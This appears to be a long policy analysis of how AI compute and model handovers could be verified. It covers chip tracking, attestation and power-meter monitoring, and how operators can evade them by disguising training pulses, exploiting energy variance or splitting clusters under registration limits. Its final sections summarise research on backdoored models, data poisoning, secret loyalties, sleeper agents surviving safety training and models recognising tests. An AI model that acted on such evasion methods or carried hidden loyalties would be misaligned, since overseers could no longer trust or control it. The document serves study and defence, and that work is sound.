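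Even when the owner of the chips is known, their location may also be unknown. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only about 3 million of the 20.2 million, or 15%. It was looking only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government with access to company records should be able to locate many more.

### The 98.5% estimate

The AI Futures Project is far more optimistic about what two cooperating governments could do. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to account for their chips and monitor how each side uses them. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team thinks the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia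 and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare.

The scenario itself puts it differently. By the end of the first year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, recommends citing the two figures separately, and goes through the steps that lead to the second one:

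1. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their holdings.
2. Within a year, the governments account for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents.
3. About 1% of sales still can't be traced to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because the chips are no longer in use.
4. Half of that 1% turns up in data centres that analysts identify from satellite images.
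5. For the remaining 0.5%, the governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

The deal in the scenario starts in 2029, when the world has far more chips than today. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the total, the total is about 280 million, and the last 0.5% is 1.4 million.

A government that saw the deal coming could start hiding chips beforehand. The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun one year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% confidence range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.5% of the implied total.

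Even that small share is a lot of compute. At 40% of their top speed, 1.5 million H100s could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, around 900 times what GPT-4's training took. The team argues that this is tolerable because the open projects would have vastly more. Alexander reports the team's calculation that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, and that the deal should achieve its aims before then.

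The calculation depends on how much progress researchers can make with relatively few chips. In the LessWrong discussion *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one participant asked what would happen if the secret project found a radically better, brain-like design. The reply was that sudden advances needing far less compute than frontier systems seem to be rare. That is a reasonable judgement about the past, but it would do little to reassure a government that had given up its own models.

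The 98.5% figure has not been tested in practice. Researchers traced the 78% in Koopmanschap and Barten's table without any power to demand records, so some improvement is almost guaranteed once governments can inspect sites and question sellers. But Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is about 3% of the world's compute, more than twice the 1.4% at the top of the AI Futures range for advance diversion. The comparison is imperfect, because the smuggling went on for years under much weaker controls and those chips may not be hidden from Beijing. Still, it suggests that diversion could exceed 1.4%, and that the amount depends heavily on how well governments police sales in the years before a deal.

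### What gives a data centre away

If the balance shows that chips are missing, someone has to find them. A working data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment is usually outdoors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* names the massive chillers as a key reason large sites can be found.

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how this changes with size.

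| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units; everything fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

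A site with 10,000 chips needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are unusual on buildings that small. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. An analyst who sees a row of cooling towers beside a small building therefore has good reason to look more closely, but a site with only 1,000 chips would not look unusual.

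There is little direct evidence for this. A program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one, but there were only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis. Smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

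Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check, because permits and company publications can't be relied on alone. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but a suspicious state can close its airspace to them.

The verifier can next check electricity records. A data centre draws almost the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Cold stores, telephone exchanges, some factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 such mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. Searching for steady loads of 10 megawatts therefore gives investigators a list of places to visit, but they couldn't pick out a 0.1-megawatt load among millions of commercial customers.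 The verifier also needs the electricity company to hand over its records, and if the state is cheating, the company may follow the government's instructions.

A large site needs transformers, chillers, network equipment and planning permission, so suppliers and local officials will have orders and permits that investigators can compare with the declared sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses this approach, combining permits and company disclosures with news reports and satellite images. Small sites are harder to find this way because they need less equipment, and many other businesses use the same kinds.

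An inspector who gets inside can recognise racks of AI chips at any of these sizes, so the hard part is deciding which buildings to inspect. A contributor to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* compared checking every data centre, without first knowing where the chips and data centres are, to looking for a needle in a haystack. By tracing sales first, inspectors could learn roughly how many chips are missing and who last had them, and a tip-off could give them the address.

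These sizes all apply to sites that nobody has tried to conceal. If the owner is hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out with full confidence, although they consider a site at the top of that range difficult to hide. They say this range is very uncertain because researchers have hardly studied concealment.

### Why finding hidden chips fails first

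Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: preventing misuse of the chips in monitored data centres, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They argue that finding hidden chips is the first job to become impossible as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

If the limit falls from 10,000 chips to 100, more owners come under the rules and monitoring and tracking cost more, but inspectors can still watch each chip whose location is known. To find undeclared chips, they have to search buildings. Each reduction in the limit makes the building they want to find look more ordinary and adds thousands of similar ones to the list.

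Published proposals set very different limits on training. MIRI's 2025 draft agreement would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, another proposal would ban those above 10²⁵, and two more would ban those above 10²⁷. Here is how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each limit if its chips ran at 40% of their top speed.

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
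|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

Breaking a limit of 10²⁷ operations quickly would take a site large enough to show up in satellite images. If the limit were 10²⁴, a site of 1,000 chips could break it in a month, and satellites would probably miss a site that small. Better algorithms will lower the sensible limit.

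If every new chip goes into a monitored data centre, inspectors only have to search for chips that already existed when the agreement began. The search also doesn't have to be able to find as few as 1,000 chips if the sales records are good enough to show that very few are missing.

### Many small sites

MIRI's draft relies on registration much more than on searching. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. That many chips would fit in two ordinary servers, and the smallest cluster that satellites reliably detect is about 600 times larger. A coalition led by the United States and China would then monitor the registered clusters. Under the draft's consolidation rules, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe them, registered chips move into monitored facilities, where inspectors at first have continuous physical access. If inspectors can't verify what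 some of the chips are doing, the operator has to switch those chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

The original definition of a cluster left a loophole. Chips counted as one cluster if they were in the same place, had fast connections between them, or worked together over any network, so training a model across thousands of small sites was forbidden. But each site on its own would fall below the limit, and if inspectors found one, the owner could deny that it was part of a larger cluster.

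MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulator that a researcher there built to work out how serious this was. It extrapolates results from published experiments on distributed training to larger networks. MIRI then changed the definition to also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

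The H20 shows why a memory limit matters. Each chip counts as about 0.15 of an H100, so under the old rule an owner could have put more than 100 of them at one site without registering. An H20 has at least 96 gigabytes of memory, so the new rule allows only 13 without registration. MIRI calculates that under the new rule, secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites.

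Such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one to install and maintain the equipment. MIRI argues that it would be impossible to keep them all hidden from foreign intelligence and to make sure that nobody talked. A bit of arithmetic supports this. Suppose there are 20,000 sites and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of exposure in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is exposed is

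1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

One exposed site might look like a small business with too many computers. MIRI expects that inspectors could find evidence there linking it to the rest of the network, but admits that an evader can make this difficult by disguising the traffic. MIRI also assumes that governments will have found a very large share of existing chips at the start, leaving few for the evader to collect.

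MIRI concludes that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. This seems right for training a frontier model from scratch, though no one has trained at the scale the simulator covers. It is less convincing for someone who already has the weights, because running a retained copy takes far fewer chips than training a new model, and the sites don't have to work together. By the earlier estimate, 160 H100s could run 4,000 copies of a large open-weight model. Those chips could be split among ten sites of 16, each exactly at MIRI's limit and therefore exempt from registration.

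Ordinary phones and computers are a smaller worry, because no government could secretly recruit enough of them to train a frontier model. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that training one such model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

Old, untraced chips matter less as the world's stock grows, provided that somebody tracks the new ones. A million missing chips would be about 5% of today's total but under 0.4% of the 280 million implied for 2029 in the AI Futures scenario. Governments could therefore make a later handover easier to check by recording every new chip now, before agreeing on anything else. If the handover agreement also stopped chip production, the old chips' share of the stock would stay at that day's level until they wore out.

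## Hardware attestation and monitoring devices

In hardware attestation, a chip or an attached device signs a statement about its identity, software, location or work. A chip can prove its identity to a remote verifier using a secret key sealed inside it, which is much harder to copy than a serial number.

### How a chip proves what it is

1. At the factory, the maker stores a secret number, the private key, in a part of the chip that ordinary software can't read. It gives verifiers a matching public key.
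2. When the chip starts up, it computes hashes of its firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) and of the programs loaded on top.
3. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip adds its hashes to the random number and signs the whole message with the private key.
5. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

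The random number stops the owner from replaying an old reply. The signature shows which chip's key produced the reply, and the hashes show what software the chip loaded, but not what that software is working on. An approved program for serving models has the same hash whether it is running the declared model or a hidden copy, so the chip would also have to hash the weights or keep a log of its work.

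Nvidia already sells chips with a feature called Confidential Computing, which shields a running program and its data from the machine's owner. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two countries could use it to run mutually approved tests on a model without either seeing the other's secrets. But they doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state.

The verifier works out the chip's rough location from how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip is at most 100*t* kilometres away. Suppose the verifier has a server in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres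 away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but not nearer. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the owner may have delayed it or the network may be busy. Timing the replies to servers in several countries narrows the chip's location to a region, but not to a building. Scher and Thiergart count this imprecision as an advantage, because a state may not want to reveal exactly where its data centres are.

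### What it means to give up a chip

In many handovers the chips would stay where they are, so the custodian needs a technical way to take control of them. It could start by revoking the old owner's keys. The chip's identity key is built into the hardware and stays the same, but the custodian can replace the keys that authorise people to configure the machine and install software. The chip's maker may still have a key for signing firmware updates, which would let it authorise new firmware even after the old owner is locked out.

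An operating licence would give the custodian more control. The chip would work only while it held a valid licence signed by the custodian, and the licence would expire after a set time or amount of computing. A chip moved to a secret site would stop working when its licence ran out.

The length of the licence determines how long stolen chips keep working. By the earlier arithmetic, 10,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month. If licences last a month and someone steals that cluster the day after a renewal, the thief has time for a training run about half the size of GPT-4's. Daily licences would prevent this, but a network failure lasting more than a day could then shut down every legitimate data centre.

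The custodian might also want some chips switched off. Attestation can't confirm that they are off, because a chip that is off can't respond, and neither can one that is running in a secret building without a network connection. The verifier has to see the chip, then seal its power connection or put a meter on it. If nobody will need the chip again, destroying it is simpler.

### Devices outside the chip

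Verifiers can also attach their own equipment to chips that have no trustworthy built-in features. Baker and colleagues divide this equipment into network taps, which intercept the data chips send one another, and analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power use.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya's working draft, describes how a verifier could use a network tap to check a data centre without learning its secrets. The tap sits on a network cable, hashes all the traffic that passes, and signs the hashes. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to load the matching data into an isolated computer. That computer checks the data against the agreed rules and releases only an answer in a format both sides have approved.

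Cankaya wants the taps to be too simple to reprogram, which leaves little for a hacker to attack. But a tap can't record work that never crosses its cable, so the draft adds checks on the servers' memory and on how busy the machines are. Cankaya expects that the parts could be bought off the shelf, and wants the whole system to cost under 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally under 1%.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) proposals put a secure processor next to each AI chip. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, this processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. It could also control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with. A sealed enclosure around the processor and the AI chip would destroy the AI chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version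 in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues think the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

A simpler device would limit how fast data can leave a group of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. Text for customers fits through the slow connection, but the updates that chips exchange during a large training run don't. The old owner could keep such a group for ordinary business without being able to add it to a big training cluster. But the owner could still use it to run a retained copy of the weights. On the earlier assumptions, 128 H100s could run about 3,200 copies of a large open-weight model.

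### Spotting training from the power supply

A meter on a data centre's power cable doesn't depend on the operator's chips or software. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues studied whether such a meter could reveal undeclared training. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, repeating this about once a second. Power use falls by roughly 30% during each pause, so the whole building's power demand pulses. Serving customers produces no steady pulse because requests start and finish at different times.

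In one simulation, a large job used 90% of a data centre's computing power and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The large job was either training or serving customers, and the detector had to determine which. Real training runs speed up and slow down, so the detector follows the pulse as its frequency drifts, using a method developed for sonar. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

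The simulated operator then tried eight kinds of disguise. The detector still caught at least 95% of five-minute samples in 43 of the 46 versions tested. The only low-overhead disguise that often worked was varying the amount of work in each training step very widely. In its strongest form, this hid training in 73% of five-minute samples without slowing the chips down.

Monitoring for longer helped considerably. After a day of monitoring, the detector had caught 87% of the runs that used the strongest disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Monitoring for more than a day would not catch all the remaining runs, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence didn't build up over time.

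In tests with a small language model, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same quality by 93%, and another version increased it by 267%. At the lower figure, an operator with 10,000 chips could do about as much training as an honest operator with 5,200. Tuning the training settings to suit the disguise reduced the extra compute only to 81%.

These results come from a model of a data centre, and nobody has repeated them with a meter on a real one. The language model had 30 million weights, so the penalty might be quite different for a frontier model. Other regular work can produce a similar pulse and set off a false alarm. An operator could also install batteries that smooth out the pulse, perhaps innocently, since grid operators want steadier demand. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

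### How much work a power meter can miss

A month later, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied a different question and got a much less encouraging result. They asked how much extra computing an operator could do without the total energy looking suspicious. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold on the Nvidia A100 they tested, so a verifier can't get the number of operations by dividing the total energy by a fixed amount. Most of the variation came from the number format, because arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers takes less energy. It also takes less time.

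An operator can exploit this by doing the declared work as cheaply as possible and spending the saved energy on hidden work. Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up. The energy saving is enough for hidden work equal to

*h* × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

times the chip's capacity. The first two numbers are the highest and lowest energy per operation for declared work in a 16-bit format, in trillionths of a joule. The third is the energy of the cheapest hidden operation, in an 8-bit format. The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the chip uses when idle.

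The hidden work also has to fit into the time left over. The 8-bit format is twice as fast, so at most 2 × (1 − *h*) fits. The two limits meet when *h* is 0.42, where both are about 1.16. In the worst case, therefore, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to about 116% of what the chip could do if it spent the whole period on declared work.

That figure assumes the operator can get every advantage at once, which may not be possible. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. If the verifier can re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and places several other restrictions on the operator, the upper limit falls to 5.9%. They measured these values on a single chip and assumed a perfect meter. They also assumed the declared work had taken place, which the verifier would have to check by other means.

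Power readings alone are a poor basis for workload accounting, because even 5.9% is a lot of computation at a large site. The hypothetical developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents has a theoretical capacity of 3.15 × 10²⁷ operations a year, and 5.9% of that is 1.9 × 10²⁶, or about nine training runs the size of GPT-4's. The real number would probably be lower, because chips rarely reach their theoretical speed and 8-bit arithmetic doesn't suit all training.

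The October detector doesn't solve this problem, because it detects the pulse that training produces. A developer running a retained copy on the same machines as its declared models would produce no such pulse. I think power meters are worth installing to discourage secret training at known sites, but they can't show that a site isn't running a hidden model. The verifier needs taps or something inside the chip to show that.

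### Who can trust the hardware

Attestation works only if the chip's private key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart consider key theft the main security problem for location checks. If someone extracts the key, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur can answer the verifier's challenges while the chip runs in Shanghai. If each chip has its own key, a thief would have to break open chips one at a time, which is slow for a cluster of 10,000. But a design flaw might let an attacker read all the keys with software.

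Physical inspection is the best way to detect a copied key. An inspector could unplug a chip and ask the verifier whether the chip's identity still responds. If it does, someone has copied the key. Enclosures that detect tampering would help too, but Cankaya thinks they are unlikely to give full protection against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever. His draft therefore also relies on guards, cameras and random inspections.

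The manufacturer could also be dishonest, or its government could pressure it. A manufacturer that installs the keys could keep copies or add a hidden weakness. China would have reason to suspect Nvidia's chips, and the United States would have reason to suspect Huawei's. One possible solution is joint design, in which both sides study an openly published design and then check that the finished chips match it. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually work, but they list comparing a scanned chip with its design among the unsolved research problems.

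Cankaya would avoid the problem by assuming that a country can't trust any chip it didn't make itself, even after inspection. Several simple devices from different suppliers would compute the same hashes, and each side would compare the results. An attacker would have to corrupt all the devices in the same way at the same time. He adds that a single failed attempt could ruin a cheating state's plan, because the state wants to stay hidden. But the state can practise on copies of the equipment first, which makes failure less likely.

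This matters less when a company hands control to its own government, if the government already trusts the company's supplier. Between rival states it is probably the hardest part. I find Cankaya's approach more realistic because it doesn't require either side to prove that a complicated chip has no hidden flaw.

Older chips are a more practical difficulty because nobody can add a secure key to a chip that was built without one. The choices are to replace the chip, attach an outside device, or send people to inspect it. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could begin at once by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Many states would find this intrusive, but it needs no new technology.

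Whoever issues operating licences can shut down another country's data centres, and so can a hacker who steals the issuer's signing key. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A custodian could also split the signing key the same way as the key to escrowed weights.

That rule needs care because a licence expires unless it is renewed. If three of five custodians have to sign each renewal, any three can shut the chips down by doing nothing. If four have to sign, any two can. Requiring more signatures to prevent hasty action would therefore make a shutdown easier. It would be safer to renew licences automatically and require a vote to stop renewal.

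### Chips that do not answer

Suppose a manufacturer's records list two million chips in a country, and 1,980,000 of them respond correctly to the verifier. Nobody can then count the same chip at two sites, and inspectors can concentrate on the other 20,000 instead of sampling the whole list.

Attestation provides no information about chips that don't report, and those are the chips that matter. A silent chip may be broken, unplugged or in a secret data centre, and even an honest country will always have some. Cankaya warns about a similar problem with taps, where a mismatched hash could come from cheating or from a random hardware fault. The agreement would collapse if verifiers treated every fault as a violation, but accepting every excuse would make it safe to cheat. He wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of further checks to determine the cause.

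Chips from a factory outside the agreement are a bigger gap, because they aren't on the verifier's list and nobody would notice that they weren't reporting. Attestation therefore makes a count faster and more reliable, but it can't replace one. Licences would at least limit the use of chips that don't report, since an unlicensed chip would eventually stop working. But this would apply only to chips built to require a licence, and most of the undeclared chips in a handover in the next few years would be older ones that run without it.

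Attestation doesn't close the gap left by rented chips, because even a valid reply from a chip in the right place doesn't show who is using it.

### Chip tracking in law and in practice

The United States has come close to requiring location checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act in November 2026. Congress was still considering it on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein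 in chip sales* (2026).

The Chip Security Act wouldn't necessarily lead to attestation. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and periodic visits to the buyer's site would count as one. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the visits don't have to be random. A smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can bring the chips back or make excuses in advance.

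The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

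On 30 November, Nvidia expanded its export compliance programmes, announcing that it will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, probably about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia will also inspect some sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply.

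The software might have caught a recent case. According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, reporters found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, and Gigabyte, which made the servers, confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. The chips' replies would have taken too long to have come from Malaysia, or the chips would have stopped replying, and either would have been a reason to visit the customer.

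Fleet Intelligence would be less useful in a treaty. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reported that it supports audits by the US Commerce Department. A rival government would therefore probably not accept it as neutral evidence.

| Tool | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Usable now, if the owner grants access |
| Software that checks chip identity and location | Deployed on more than 100,000 GPUs |
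| Confidential Computing | On sale, but perhaps not secure against states |
| Power meters to detect training | Tested in simulation |
| Power meters to limit total computing | Measured on one chip, with weak results |
| Network taps for treaty verification | Proposed, with a draft design |
| FlexHEG processors and enclosures | Proposed |
| Operating licences for a custodian | Proposed |

If Congress passed the Chip Security Act, it would cover only chips that are exported or moved within a foreign country. An American company that handed over its frontier AI would probably have most of its chips in the United States, where the act would require no location checks.

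## Hidden access left in models and infrastructure

Attestation can show that an approved program is running on a known chip, but the old owner may still be able to steer that program, read its work or switch it off. This can happen even if the custodian holds the only copy of the weights and has found every chip.

The old owner may keep access through the model or through the infrastructure around it. It may have trained hidden behavior into the model, or it may still control an account, a signing key, an update channel, a piece of firmware or a contractor with remote access. The custodian has to deal with both, because new passwords don't change what the model learned in training, and a trustworthy model is little use if a former executive can log in and replace it.

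### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A backdoor makes a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A model might normally write sound code but add a security hole when the phrase appears.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, defines a broader problem, secret loyalty, in which a model advances the interests of a particular actor (the principal) without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The model may do this only in narrow circumstances, or it may judge for itself when and how to help. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, considered the most severe long-term threat to be a model that schemes for its principal without any trigger, though they judged that models at the time were not yet capable of this.

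A model with a broad loyalty to its former owner would suit that owner well, because the owner wouldn't have to get a trigger to the model. For example, if the custodian used the model to search sales records for hidden chips, the model could overlook the former owner's chips.

Models can also favour someone without anyone planning it. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues. xAI said this was unintended.

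Data poisoning, the adding of harmful examples to training data, is one way to plant hidden behaviour in a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 250 documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number of documents needed hardly grew with model size. They also report that a security researcher put a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. An honest developer could therefore hand over a model that contains somebody else's backdoor.

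### What the proofs say

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to find by any feasible test. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

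One of their constructions works on any model that sorts inputs into categories. It uses a digital signature, which is easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the key. A tester who can only send inputs to the model will not find any input on which it differs from the clean version. Even examples of altered applications would not help the bank produce new ones. But the proof doesn't cover a tester who can examine the weights, as a custodian can.

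Some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. To plant one, the company uses the agreed data and training method but tampers with the random numbers that training starts from. Telling these numbers from properly generated ones would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

This weakens one of the authenticity checks described earlier, in which the verifier re-runs parts of the training. The re-run would match because the developer did train the model that way. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together.

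These constructions apply only to simple networks with one hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof doesn't carry over to ordinary trained models because it relies on knowing how an honest network's weights would be distributed, and nobody has a formula for that in a trained model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the idea to language models, but the result holds only if honest developers also scramble their finished models with a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

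In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved a stronger result for deeper networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. With the right settings, even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell a backdoored network from a clean one. Whoever holds the key can find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. However, the proof requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and it places other restrictions on the later layers. None of these proofs covers a frontier language model trained in the usual way.

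*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) found that defenders can recover backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels on poisoned examples. Training can install such a backdoor only by learning the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the poisoning also fails. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted recovery.

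That result is of limited use to a custodian because it requires examples of the trigger, which investigators often get only after someone has used the backdoor. A former owner that ran the whole training process could also have gone beyond poisoning labels by tampering with the random numbers or editing the weights directly.

### How well audits find planted behaviour

In 2024, Anthropic's "sleeper agents" study showed that backdoors could survive safety training, the further training developers use to remove harmful behaviour. Training the model on attempts to provoke the bad behaviour could hide the backdoor instead of removing it, according to Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026).

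Detection has improved since then, at least for simple backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the response in advance. It flagged 36 of 41 models that had fixed-response backdoors and none of 13 clean ones. If it did equally well on a frontier model, a clean result would lower an estimated 20% chance of such a backdoor to about 3%. But the tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and the paper concludes that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model.

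Secret loyalties are harder to find. Lamerton and Roger trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage extreme actions that favoured one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The main models encouraged such actions in about 70% of the intended situations and almost never did so for a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by questioning them in five ways, 30 attempts at a time. The audits found nothing until the auditors knew which politician the model favoured. Even then, the best result was 17%. (These audits did not examine the weights, which might have worked better.)

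A custodian has an advantage here because it can guess that the principal is the old owner, its executives or its government. It could put the same situations to the model with different names and compare the answers. It needs this comparison because even a model that was never trained to be loyal can look loyal. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor both the politician's name and the situation, one of the models without loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations.

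The situations a loyalty might depend on are harder to guess than the names of its possible principals. With 5 possible principals, 200 possible situations and 20 conversations for each combination, the custodian would need 20,000 conversations, and would still miss a loyalty that depended on a situation nobody had thought of.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with a wider range of hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours included a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and the models were trained not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best tool. On the hardest models to audit, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%.

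Even these figures overstate the investigator's ability, since it could make nine wrong guesses and still be counted as successful. A custodian with ten suspicions would have to work out which was true, if any. Sheshadri and colleagues consider this easier than thinking of the right suspicion.

Training data seems to help more than questioning the model does. In a 2025 exercise, four teams searched a model for an objective that another team had planted, and three found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data and the team without access to the data failed. Lamerton and Roger also used an AI monitor to rate samples of the training data. When one-eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples the monitor rated most suspicious were poisoned.

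Finding a few hundred poisoned documents in a frontier model's data would be much harder. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, or about 87 billion documents of 1,150 tokens each. If 250 are poisoned, a random sample of a million has about a 0.3% chance of including even one.

### When a model recognises a test

A behavioural test is reliable only if the model behaves the same way during the test as it does afterwards. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists models' ability to recognise tests as one weakness of behavioural checks. A model may recognise a test that is unusually tidy, describes an implausible emergency or resembles published tests from its training data.

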